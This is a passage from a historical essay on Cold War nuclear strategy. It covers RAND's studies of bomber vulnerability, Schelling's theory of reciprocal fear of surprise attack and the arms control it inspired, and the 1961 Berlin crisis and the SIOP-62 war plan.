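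Bombers based in the United States weren't safe either. The team calculated that a surprise attack with 120 bombs would destroy 75 to 85% of the medium bombers, but that adequate warning would cut the loss to under 20%, because crews could fly the aircraft away. Many bases were too close to the edge of the planned radar network to get that warning.

The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and landing them overseas only to refuel. They would spend two or three hours on the ground near the Soviet Union. The Air Force would have more refuelling bases than it needed, use dummy aircraft and feints, and vary its stops, partly at random. Random variation is the minimax strategy in matching pennies, and it is about as close as the study came to game theory. The team assumed Soviet attacks of various sizes, let each side adapt to the other's main choices, and compared the costs,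 but it did not solve a game.

The analysis also counted against one argument planners might make for attacking the Soviet air force first, which was that SAC could destroy it and then operate safely from overseas bases. Wohlstetter and colleagues expected Soviet bombers to escape on warning, as American ones could, and noted that American knowledge of Soviet airfields was poor and getting worse. By the time SAC had made the overseas bases safe, it would already have destroyed its main industrial targets.

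### Why survivors matter more than totals

An example with invented numbers shows why the Soviet attack changed the answer so much. Suppose 600 bombers are split evenly among 20 bases, and the Soviets send three bombs to each base. Each bomb has a 60% chance of arriving and destroying everything there. A base survives only if all three bombs fail, which has a 6.4% chance of happening (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so about 38 bombers survive on average. If the same bombers are spread over 60 bases, the same 60 bombs allow only one per base. Each base then has a 40% chance of surviving, and 240 bombers survive on average.

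The table extends the example to a Soviet attack three times as large and to other ways of protecting the force.

| American force | Average survivors, 60 bombs | Average survivors, 180 bombs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 bombers on 20 bases | 38 | 0 |
| 1,200 bombers on 20 bases | 77 | 0 |
| 600 bombers on 60 bases | 240 | 38 |
| 600 bombers on 20 bases, three-quarters of them airborne in time | 460 | 450 |
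| 600 bombers on 20 bases, in shelters that cut each bomb's chance to 10% | 437 | 232 |

Doubling the crowded force adds only 39 survivors. Without dispersal or protection, the Air Force would need 3,750 bombers to have 240 left. Dispersal works much better, but the Soviets can offset it by building more bombs, which usually cost less than bases. Flying the bombers away is the most robust measure in the table, because extra bombs can't destroy planes that have already left, but it fails completely if there is no warning.

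The team calculated that better defences for the overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30% but lowered the cost of each surviving bomber by 35%, which implies that the share surviving roughly doubled.

The example also shows what the Soviets would gain by attacking first. Sixty bombs cut the American retaliation from 600 bombers to 38 if the force is crowded together, but only to 460 if most of it can escape. Kahn and Mann's two neighbours faced the same temptation to strike first, and Schelling included it in his model of mutual fear.

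### Shelters, false alarms and fail-safe

The team next turned to missiles, which could arrive with almost no warning. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) conceded that the defences then planned or recommended for SAC, including much of what they themselves had advised, would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM).

RAND's analysts came to favour hardening, which means building shelters strong enough to withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) calculated that, on its assumptions, the Soviets could destroy 80% of SAC's unprotected force with 250 missiles. If SAC put its aircraft in shelters that could withstand a blast pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, the Soviets would need 16,800 missiles to do the same damage. The difference depended on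 early missiles being inaccurate, with half of them landing more than five nautical miles from the target. Shelters were much less useful against a bomber that could drop a large bomb accurately, so RAND also wanted better warning.

Dispersal had a smaller place in the plan. The Air Force intended to expand from 29 bomber bases in the United States to 55, which RAND welcomed because the Soviets would have to send a larger and more noticeable force to attack them. But RAND judged that even a proposed 330 bases would not be enough. Matching Soviet bombs with American bases was "an expensive race that we would surely lose". The whole programme of shelters, radar, alert crews and emergency airfields would cost about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence.

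A commander who waited for certain evidence of an attack might lose his bombers on the ground, but one who sent them to their targets on a doubtful radar signal might start a war by mistake. RAND proposed a "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers would take off on an ambiguous warning, fly to a set point and turn back there unless they received an order to continue.

Under the fail-safe rule, bombers return home if a message is lost. Suppose instead that bombers carried on unless recalled, that there were three false alarms a year, and that one recall in a thousand failed. Over ten years, the chance of at least one accidental attack would be about 3%. The drawback of the fail-safe rule is that an enemy who destroys the commanders or their radios may prevent retaliation, so RAND also recommended sheltered control rooms and mobile headquarters. By the end of the decade, SAC was using a version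 of the rule, which it called positive control. This is probably the clearest case in the 1950s of strategic analysis making an accidental war less likely.

RAND also argued against relying on preemption to make up for SAC's vulnerability. It said that a large but unprotected SAC would give the Soviets the chance to win "if and only if" they struck first, and so would invite an attack. It also doubted that a president could decide to preempt quickly and secretly enough. Preventive war needed a protected SAC as well, to stop the Soviets from attacking while the United States got ready.

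### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

Almost all of this work was secret. Wohlstetter decided to write for the public because he was frustrated with the Air Force, according to an essay quoted by the bookseller AbeBooks. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) attacked the popular belief that deterrence was automatic once both sides had hydrogen bombs. *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter version in January 1959.

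Albert Wohlstetter distinguished between the ability to strike first and the ability to strike second, and he listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. It had to be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, have enough fuel to reach the enemy, get through enemy air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated. A force that failed to meet any one of these requirements would not deter an attack, however well it met the other five.

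Wohlstetter criticized the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles with warheads and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers were in separate, extremely strong shelters, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack that size. He also mocked "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", in which the Russians flew over the Arctic into the best American radar. He criticized the British physicist Blackett, who in 1956 had thought it unlikely that anyone could fit a hydrogen bomb into a long-range missile. This mistake undermined Blackett's calculations about how safe the bomber bases were.

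In the article, Wohlstetter argued that the United States should not aim to match Soviet weapons, because even a large bomber force might not deter an attack if it could not survive one. Readers often missed this point. He also expected a "vast increase" in the Soviet capacity to attack with little warning, and said that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s. Readers who found this warning more vivid than his argument against matching could easily conclude that the country needed more weapons of every kind.

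### What the Air Force accepted and what it resisted

By April 1954 the Air Force had begun planning to keep some of its B-47 wings in the United States and have them stop overseas on the way to their targets. RAND had already given its briefings by then, so they could have influenced the plan. But SAC had always meant to use its heaviest bombers in much this way, and the Air Defense Command had produced a study of the vulnerability problem in February 1953, a month before RAND's summary report. The original plan was made when the Soviets had few atomic bombs, and it would probably have changed as their stockpile grew. RAND sped up the change and worked out how to do it cheaply.

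By 1956 the Air Force was also planning to store bombs at the bomber bases and hoped to keep a third of the force on alert. RAND was still unhappy with the details. It calculated that only 28 of the 55 bases planned for 1962 would get adequate warning, even if the Air Force made the radar improvements RAND recommended.

The main failure was that the Air Force never built bomber shelters. It argued about whether to harden its aircraft, disperse them or buy more. According to Field, General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC until 1957, dismissed the vulnerability problem because he was confident that secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union would give him time to get his bombers into the air. Those flights began only in 1956, so they cannot explain his attitude when Wohlstetter's team first briefed the Air Force. RAND thought that relying on such intelligence was dangerous because preparations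 for an attack can look like an exercise, and anyone asking whether the Soviets were about to attack could expect no better answer than "Perhaps".

LeMay had another reason for not worrying. Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) reports that LeMay told Robert Sprague, one of the leaders of the Gaither Committee, that he would destroy the Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. If that account is right, LeMay planned to avoid the second-strike problem by striking first. This made sense for a commander with vulnerable bombers, and RAND had warned that a vulnerable force would encourage the same behaviour in the Soviets.

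LeMay also disliked the ICBM, the weapon that was easiest to harden. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that he called ICBMs "political and psychological weapons" and wanted the money spent on equipment to help his bombers get through Soviet defences. General Thomas White made the ICBM the Air Force's highest research priority in May 1954 over LeMay's objections. In *Nuclear Heuristics*, a sympathetic collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, Zarate and Sokolski (2009) credit Wohlstetter and his colleagues with introducing the idea of putting these missiles in hardened underground silos. The Air Force eventually accepted hardening for missiles but not for bombers. The Navy's Polaris submarines offered another solution, which the Air Force had reasons to resent.

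Some officers thought Wohlstetter wanted to abandon the overseas bases. He replied to one of them, a General Smith, in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Wohlstetter called the bases "indispensable" and said he had discussed only one of their functions.

### The missile gap

RAND insisted that it generally assumed less Soviet capability than American intelligence did. Its forecast of a missile attack in 1961 nevertheless assumed 250 ICBMs arriving almost together. In September 1961, American intelligence officially estimated that the Soviets had only four in operation.

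RAND assumed that slightly fewer than half of the missiles would launch and fly properly, and that each one reaching a base area had about a 40% chance of damaging the aircraft there. On those assumptions, 250 missiles would damage about 70% of SAC's bombers and tankers, while four would, on average, hit the bombers on less than one base. The study's bomber attacks were less far-fetched, since one needed 148 aircraft and another only 56. But they required crews to fly around American radar with almost no mistakes, in an operation the Soviets could never fully rehearse.

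Planning for the worst case was reasonable when it meant spending an extra 5% on protection, but it was a poor way to decide how many missiles to buy. RAND acknowledged this in 1956, when it declined to say whether the country needed more B-52s. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Wohlstetter and Rowen asked whether large numbers of hardened missiles would be enough for deterrence or would amount to "overkill".

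Others drew a simpler lesson. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a response to Wohlstetter's article, used his point about survivors to argue that deterrent strength "must be overwhelming — not marginal". After the Soviets launched the first satellite in 1957, fear of a surprise attack merged with belief in a missile gap, a large Soviet lead in ICBMs expected to open around 1960. The Gaither Committee, which heard Wohlstetter's findings, warned that SAC was vulnerable, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that made him doubt the gap, but he kept them secret. *The Science of Strategy* treats this secrecy as a reason to think Kennedy did not invent the charge.

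Satellite pictures showed that the United States was ahead by nearly ten to one. Kennedy expanded the missile programmes even after he learned this, so fear of a Soviet lead cannot fully explain the build-up. The analysts were not solely to blame for the false estimates, which began with the intelligence services and suited the Air Force. But Wohlstetter's authority had made the fear more credible, and his article gave readers no way to tell a possible Soviet attack from a probable one.

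Bernard Brodie agreed that the bombers needed protection, but he later came to think that the balance had never been delicate. A Soviet leader would have to gamble his country on destroying nearly everything at once, and it was hard to see what prize would make that worthwhile. Albert Wohlstetter's strongest evidence against this view was Pearl Harbor, which Roberta Wohlstetter was studying. In 1956 RAND pointed out that American officers had thought a Japanese attack too risky to be probable, while Japanese planners, most of whom rated their chances below even, went ahead anyway. A note in *The Science of Strategy* objects that the Japanese did not expect to lose ten cities to atomic bombs in return. This objection seriously weakens the analogy, but it assumes that ten bombs would get through, and Albert Wohlstetter's whole argument was that they might not.

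Critics also charged that Wohlstetter accepted nuclear war as inevitable, or even wanted to learn how to fight one. Paul Warnke, who had been President Carter's arms control director, made roughly the second charge in 1987. The record of the 1950s mostly supports Wohlstetter. He wrote that deterrence was "neither inevitable nor impossible", and in 1963, in a passage that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, he called "Destroy the Russians or they'll destroy us" a counsel of desperation. He proposed to reduce the fear of a surprise attack by making such an attack pointless, which left less reason to strike first in a crisis.

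RAND acknowledged in 1956 that the Soviets could protect their bombers in the same way, and that the United States therefore could not count on destroying them even if it attacked first. It called the protection of the American force the most important element of stability, but did not ask whether Americans should want the Soviet force to be safe too.

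## Schelling's theory of surprise attack and the arms control it inspired, 1958–1963

Thomas Schelling took up the question that RAND's basing studies had left out, and concluded that Americans should want the Soviet nuclear force to be as safe from attack as their own. He was an outsider to the subject, a Yale economist who had spent one summer at RAND. On leave in London early in 1958, he wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). By December, during a year at RAND, he had finished a companion paper on disarmament. Both became chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960, reissued 1980). Arms controllers later treated these ideas as the foundation of their work, so this is one of the most likely cases of strategic theory reducing the risk of nuclear war.

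### The burglar and the threshold

Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave. But either may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has this fear. Two nuclear powers are in a similar position if both prefer peace to a successful surprise attack, but would rather strike first than second.

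In a simple version of the problem, a government loses nothing in peace, L1 if it strikes first, and a larger amount, L2, if the enemy strikes first. If it puts the probability of an enemy attack at *p*, its expected loss is *p* × L2 from waiting and L1 from striking. Striking therefore gives the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than L1/L2.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if the enemy struck first (L2). If its own first strike would destroy much of the enemy's force and cut that loss to 60 (L1), it does better to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If the enemy's missiles are in silos and submarines, a first strike saves very little, so L1 might be 95 and the government should wait unless it is more than 95% sure of an attack. If a radar signal leaves its officers 80% sure, waiting has an expected loss of 80, so the government should strike if L1 is 60 and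 wait if L1 is 95.

Putting one side's missiles in silos raises the other side's threshold for striking first. Soviet silos therefore restrain American leaders, which is why Schelling cared about the safety of Soviet weapons. If the Soviets have to worry that their force is exposed, he wrote, "we have to worry about it too".

His own version scores the outcomes as gains. Peace is worth 1, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack *h*, and suffering a surprise attack −*h*. The threshold is then 1 − *h*, or 50% if *h* is one half. He also gives a general formula that weighs the loss from attacking by mistake against the loss from wrongly failing to attack. It reduces to L1/L2 if a first strike leads to the same loss whether or not the enemy was about to launch. That is a simplification, because a strike against an enemy who is already launching would hit some empty silos and save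 less. The formula also leaves out any reluctance to start a nuclear war, which would raise the threshold. Nobody could measure L1 or L2 with any confidence, so the formula was useful mainly for judging whether a change in weapons would raise or lower the threshold.

### How fear feeds fear

Schelling wanted to know whether a small suspicion could grow into a war through a chain of "he thinks we think he'll attack". He started with a game in which each side has a fixed chance, known to both sides, of attacking without good reason, perhaps through madness or an accident. Wilson (2019) reports in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* that Schelling was disappointed because the fears did not build on one another.

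Suppose that both thresholds are 60% and that each side has a 10% chance of attacking for no reason. Neither side has grounds to strike, and each can work out that the other has none, so the risk from each side stays at 10%. If the Soviet chance rises to 65%, the Americans should strike first. The Soviets can work this out and should strike too, even though the American chance of attacking for no reason is still only 10%. In this game the risk of attack either stays at its starting level or becomes a certainty.

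In April 1958, both American and Soviet officials raised the danger that bombers launched on a false alarm could start a war. The previous autumn, SAC had begun keeping up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Its fail-safe rule was supposed to stop a false alarm from turning into an attack. But when SAC's commander explained the procedure to the National Security Council, Secretary of State Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake the flights for a real attack and launch their own. Wilson also cites a press conference that month at which the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets, each sent up by a false alarm, could meet over the Arctic and each conclude that the other was attacking.

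Schelling's next model dealt with this sort of danger. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given amount of money and ingenuity, rules that reduce one mistake make the other more common. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will respond on less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other side sees this and starts responding on less evidence too.

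How far the process goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, for illustration, that each side adds half a percentage point to its own risk of mistaken attack for every point added to the other's. If an incident raises the American risk by one point, the Soviets add half a point, the Americans add another quarter, and so on, until the American risk is 1.33 points higher and the Soviet risk 0.67 points higher. If each side instead adds 0.9 of a point for every point, the increases are 5.3 and 4.7. If each adds more than a full point, the risks keep growing without limit. Schelling called a system "stable" if it settled down after a disturbance and "explosive" if it did not. The system is stable if the two reaction rates multiplied together come to less than one.

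Even a stable outcome is worse than it need be, because each side sets its warning system without accounting for the danger this creates for the other. Schelling found that if the two sides were alike and could enforce a bargain, the best identical arrangement would be to have no warning systems at all. RAND, by contrast, had spent years recommending better warning. He recognized that this bargain would be very hard to enforce, since neither side could inspect the other's instructions to officers for reading radar screens, and a government would discover cheating only once it was at war.

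### Safe weapons and exposed cities

The companion paper is about which weapons make a surprise attack tempting. A weapon that can only kill civilians gives its owner no reason to strike first, because it doesn't threaten the enemy's retaliatory force. But if a weapon is accurate enough to destroy sheltered missiles, its owner has a reason to use it before those missiles are launched. The paper therefore gives governments the odd-sounding advice to protect their own missiles and avoid threatening the other side's.

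Schelling compared the result to an exchange of hostages, in which each side holds the other's population as security for good behaviour. *Some Like it Cold* (Sent 2006), a critical survey of his influence, describes the paradox as protecting populations by protecting missiles. The threshold formula gives the same answer. City defences lower a country's losses from a war it starts, and probably work best when its first strike has already weakened the retaliation. L1 then falls by more than L2, and the threshold falls with it. Officials later used this argument to support the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Schelling left civil defence an open question in 1958, because shelters might be worth having for other dangers, such as a limited war or mischief by a third country.

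Schelling was just as unorthodox about submarines. The Navy was urgently looking for ways to detect Soviet ones. He agreed that it had to try, if only to learn how to hide American submarines, but thought Americans should hope detection proved impossible. If neither side could find the other's submarine missiles, neither would need to rush to launch its own.

Schelling also denied that fewer weapons were always safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of that country's missiles.

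| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | Just over a half | Just over 200 |
| 400 | Just over three-quarters | More than 800 |
| 800 | Just over seven-eighths | More than 2,400 |

An attacker facing 200 missiles needs 200 of its own, but one facing 800 needs 2,400. A treaty allowing each side 800 missiles could therefore be safer than one allowing 200, because a side that cheated would have to build and hide far more missiles to gain an advantage. Schelling warned that this reasoning was too simple to be a strong argument for arms races. It also assumes that one missile can destroy at most one other, which stopped being true when missiles began to carry several warheads.

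In Schelling's model, a country's own ability to achieve surprise can also be a liability. If *h* is one half and the enemy has a 60% chance of attacking by mistake, waiting is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1, and attacking is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. You therefore attack, the enemy foresees this and attacks too, and you both score 0. If you were unable to surprise him, attacking would be worth 0, so you would wait, and he would know it. You would therefore gain by buying your enemy a better alarm system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

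### Where the idea of stability came from

Scholars have usually assumed that the idea of stability follows from the logic of deterrence, since vulnerable forces tempt both sides to strike first and protected ones do not. The political scientist Robert Jervis credits Schelling with framing this logic as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Wilson argues instead that Schelling took the idea of stability from the macroeconomics he had learned in the 1940s.

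Schelling wrote his doctoral dissertation on Keynesian models, which treat the economy as a system that adjusts to disturbances. If businesses invest more, incomes rise, and people spend part of the extra income, which raises other people's incomes. The total increase is finite as long as people spend less than the whole of each rise in income. This is the Keynesian multiplier, and it is the same kind of sum as the one for the two warning systems. In 1946 Schelling called an economic system without a finite multiplier "explosive", the word he used for nuclear alarms twelve years later. His 1958 test for stability depends on which of two curves crosses the other from below, and he had applied the same test to a graph of national income in 1947. A Prisoner's Dilemma could not have produced the idea, because the players in that game always attack.

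The dates also support Wilson's case. Schelling wrote his first paper months before Wohlstetter wrote "The Delicate Balance of Terror". Wilson finds no sign that Schelling had seen RAND's main reports on bomber vulnerability, and the paper does not distinguish between first and second strikes. Wohlstetter began to mention the "stability of the balance of terror" in his speaking notes in May 1958, the month after Schelling's paper started to circulate. In a September draft he wrote that the balance was "unstable", crossed the word out, and added that it took ingenuity to devise a "stable equilibrium". By December Schelling had in turn adopted RAND's ideas, and defined a stable balance as one in which neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. Within two years Bernard Brodie and Henry Kissinger were writing in the same terms.

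Wilson is convincing about the mathematics and the spread of the vocabulary. He is less convincing when he treats the link between stability and protected forces as something strategists added afterwards. The same link follows from the threshold formula without any Keynesian theory, so it could be right even if its origin was accidental. When Wilson asked Schelling, he saw no connection between his two kinds of stability. But the word "stability" did not imply any one policy. Wilson cites C. W. Sherwin, who in 1956 described a "truly stable state" as one in which your own forces and cities are safe and the enemy's are not.

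By Wilson's dates, Wohlstetter's group had recommended protecting the bombers years before Schelling wrote his paper, so the new theory mostly explained that policy after the fact. Schelling's more original contribution was to apply the argument to both sides, which gave the United States a reason to seek agreements with an enemy it did not trust.

### From theory to arms control

Schelling's theory did not influence the first talks on surprise attack. Eisenhower had proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's aircraft, and in July 1958 the Soviets accepted his proposal for a conference of experts on surprise attack. American preparations were hurried. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) finished its report on 15 August. In *Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, described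 a two-day meeting at which scientists had discussed how to study the problem. In late September, according to *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (1958), the government still had to decide whether its delegates could discuss limits on forces or only methods of inspection.

That choice mattered a great deal for the theory because Schelling thought inspection alone was nearly hopeless in an age of missiles and would have to be combined with restrictions on where forces could be. But he wrote this in December, when the conference was almost over. RAND had a better chance of influencing the American position, since it supplied background papers and some of the delegation, and Wohlstetter served as an adviser.

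The experts met in Geneva in November and parted in December without an agreement. The chemist George Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that he had grown steadily more worried during the meetings. Inspection would show the Soviets how the United States deployed and protected its striking forces, giving them a great advantage if it then failed to warn of an attack. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he had these doubts while the Americans were presenting papers in favour of inspection. Schelling saw the same difficulty. A hurricane had once immobilised a very large part of the American B-36 force, and he thought it much better for the Soviets not to know exactly when such a thing had happened.

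The theory probably gained more from the conference than it contributed. In 1960 Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* attributed much of a "widespread change" in thinking about arms control to the attention that surprise attack had received. The government's scientists also concluded from the conference that the country needed to be much better prepared on the technical problems of limiting arms, a view Killian passed on in *Letter From Killian to Herter*.

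Schelling's ideas reached officials more directly in 1961. He and Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control*, a short book that grew out of a study group at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, reports that members of the incoming Kennedy administration received copies within weeks of the inauguration. The book treats arms control as a way for enemies to reduce the danger that their weapons will lead to a war neither wants. On 2 May a panel under Schelling reported to John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, on war by accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. There is good evidence that the theory reached decision-makers, but it is harder to find a decision they would not have made without it.

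The best candidate for an arms control measure inspired by Schelling's theory is the hotline, the direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. Schelling had argued in 1958 for standing arrangements for enemies to communicate in a crisis, and his panel reported two years before the agreement. Other people had also pressed for a direct line, among them Gerard Smith of the State Department and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when urgent messages took hours to arrive, did far more than any paper to convince both governments. Schelling and his colleagues probably helped to have the proposal ready, but the crisis would probably have led to something like it without them.

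The hotline was also much less than Schelling had wanted, because it carried messages but gave neither side a way to check them. He thought words would be enough in a few cases. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident on a Soviet base, for example, the Soviets could quickly assure the Americans that they did not take it for an attack. But in most crises, he thought, a government would have to prove where its forces were and that it could not exploit a pause. He suggested giving any inspectors who monitored a nuclear test ban more staff and equipment than the job required, so that both sides could use them in an emergency.

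The evidence linking Schelling's theory to locks on nuclear weapons is weaker. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American weapons in Europe, where some were on allied aircraft with few American guards. The main worry was that someone might use one without the president's permission. Fred Iklé of RAND had recommended locks in a 1958 study of accidental and unauthorised explosions. In his game, Schelling took the chance of an unauthorised attack as given and explored how the other side would respond to that chance. The game shows why American locks would make the Soviets safer and calmer, but the proposal for locks came from people who studied the weapons themselves.

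Schelling brought the subject to a wider public in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960), an article about how an accidental war might start. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published it, and *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reprinted it. Schelling argued that accidental war was the central problem of deterrence, while most strategists had treated it as a separate problem.

### Stability and the uses of risk

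In Texas National Security Review's *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin*, Gavin first complains that nobody has settled what strategic stability means. "Stability" became "strategic stability", and then analysts added "crisis stability", with little explanation. He recalls that officials and academics told him stability was the goal of American policy, but looked at him as if he were crazy when he asked for a definition.

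Gavin also thinks that Schelling contradicted himself. *Strategy and Arms Control* seeks to lower the risk of a war that nobody wants, but *The Strategy of Conflict*, written at about the same time, explains how to use that risk. A threat to start an all-out war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can press its opponent by raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls, and let him decide how much danger he can bear. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and the practice is known as brinkmanship. Jervis, who was sympathetic to Schelling, noticed the same tension between the reassurance Schelling recommended in arms control and the resolve he recommended in deterrence.

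Wilson's explanation draws on Schelling's 1949 argument that a government could jolt a stagnant economy into full employment with a sudden planned inflation, after which the economy would settle down again. Wilson thinks Schelling saw a risky threat in the same way, as a shock to a stable system. If so, Schelling's own model did not justify this reasoning, because its test for stability covers only small disturbances. A large one, such as a nuclear explosion, could take either side past the threshold at which it ought to attack.

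American promises to allies are a more practical difficulty. The Soviet Union and its allies had larger conventional forces in Europe, and the United States had promised to use nuclear weapons first if necessary to defend West Germany. Gavin argues that a president who accepted mutual vulnerability could hardly make this promise believable. In terms of the formula, the closer L1 comes to L2, the less reason the Soviets have to think the Americans would strike first for West Germany. If the West Germans stopped believing the promise, they might want nuclear weapons of their own, which could have provoked a war. So the United States kept building weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles, and never fully accepted the vulnerability that stability required. Soviet planners also did not share the American idea of stability.

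Schelling's companion paper of 1958 ends by addressing these tensions, though Gavin says in his interview that he can't find evidence that Schelling grappled with them. Schelling acknowledged that two invulnerable forces might cancel each other out, leaving the Soviets free to attack other countries. He replied that invulnerable forces make a threat of massive retaliation less believable but a threat of limited retaliation more believable. If neither side could hope to disarm the other, the Soviets would be less likely to mistake a small strike for the beginning of an all-out one. His argument depends on Soviet leaders reading a nuclear explosion on their territory as a limited gesture.

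The complaint about definitions is easier to answer. In a 2013 foreword that Gavin quotes, Schelling wrote that "we all knew what was meant by stability". He had a point, at least about the core idea. A balance is stable in a crisis if neither side can gain much by striking first, and the threshold formula defines this precisely enough to compare missiles. The term becomes vague when people use it for good relations between the superpowers or an end to the arms race, which the formula does not cover.

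Gavin makes a deeper criticism of the history that Schelling and his colleagues relied on. They had concluded from Pearl Harbor and 1914 that wars could begin by surprise or through military timetables. Historians now see the war of 1914 as mainly the result of deliberate political choices, and American leaders in 1941 knew that their demands on Japan made war very likely. Gavin adds that a political bargain eased the dispute over Germany, the most dangerous of the period, in 1963, while the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority. Under the bargain, West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons and the Soviets would stop pressing their claims on West Berlin.

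He is right that political quarrels cause most wars, but the theory is consistent with that. Politics largely determines *p*, the probability that each side gives to an attack, and the weapons determine how high *p* can go before one side should strike. A settlement like that of 1963 lowers *p*, and safer forces reduce the danger when there is no settlement. The record before 1945 offers little reassurance about false alarms, because no government then had to decide within minutes whether a signal on a screen was the start of a war.

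The advice about risk is harder to defend on these grounds, because a government that follows it raises *p* on purpose. Schelling conceded that an exchange of limited nuclear blows could grow into total destruction, "either slowly or by explosion". In July 1961, while the Soviets were demanding that Western troops leave West Berlin, he sent the White House a paper on how Kennedy might use nuclear weapons there.

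## The Berlin crisis of 1961

Schelling's July paper went to President Kennedy, who had few military choices between losing a small battle in Germany and starting a general nuclear war. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany and had a garrison of about 12,000 American, British and French soldiers. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had threatened the Western position there since November 1958. At Vienna in June 1961 he gave Kennedy until December to negotiate a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". Otherwise he would sign a treaty with East Germany alone, which he said would end Western rights in the city. Meanwhile, East Germans were escaping to the West through Berlin, and on 13 August their government closed the border and began to build the Wall.

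The West could not have saved West Berlin with conventional forces. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that it would take seven divisions to gain five days, and about fifty to defeat the Soviet forces in East Germany. American plans therefore relied on sending a small force down the autobahn, then larger ones, in the hope that the Soviets would give way. If they didn't, the next step was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, the plan for general nuclear war.

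### SIOP-62

The first SIOP took effect on 1 April 1961. With an hour's warning, the United States would launch the bombers and missiles it kept on alert, and with a little over a day's warning it would launch everything.

| | Alert force | Full force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | 1,459 | 3,423 |
| Total explosive power, in megatons | about 2,164 | about 7,847 |
| Aim points | 480 | 1,077 |
| Share of the Soviet population killed | 37% | 54% |
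| Estimated dead in all countries | 175 million | 285 million |

The average weapon in the full force was about 150 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In June 1961, the Chiefs gave Kennedy's officials somewhat lower estimates of the deaths an attack would cause. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that they estimated the full force would kill 108 million Soviets and 104 million Chinese. The United States would have attacked China whether or not it had joined the war.

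The best contemporary critique of the plan was *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* by Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working for McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. Kaysen (1961) thought the official death estimates were too low because they counted only people who died within 72 hours. He also described how the planners had arrived at so large an attack. They gave each target points for importance, about five million points in all, grouped 3,729 targets under 1,077 aim points, and assigned the most important to the forces most likely to survive and get through.

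The average weapon had only a 57% chance of exploding on its target. If those chances are independent, two weapons give an 81% chance that at least one will do so, and three give 92%. The plan averaged an 87% chance per aim point, which helps explain why about a thousand aim points needed more than three thousand weapons.

So calculation was already shaping nuclear policy, with the same specification problem that had troubled RAND. The planners' score rose with every target destroyed but did not fall as more civilians were killed. Kaysen's sharpest complaint was that nobody had considered whether American targeting might affect Soviet targeting. The planners expected the Soviets to hit American cities anyway, so they saw no reason to spare Soviet ones. The plan's sixteen options differed only in how many weapons would be ready to launch.

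Kaysen also found a danger in the fail-safe procedure. If SAC launched its bombers on a false alarm and recalled them at the last moment, the returning aircraft would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again, so commanders might be reluctant to accept that an alarm was false. The procedure still made accidental war less likely, but in a long crisis each recall would leave the country briefly weaker.

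### Schelling's paper on Berlin

In "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis", dated 5 July, Schelling wanted an option between defeat and the SIOP. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, he thought that the Soviets would not believe an early threat of all-out attack, and that the United States was unlikely to stop fighting after losing a conventional battle. He also saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win the battle, since the fighting would then either pause or grow into general war.

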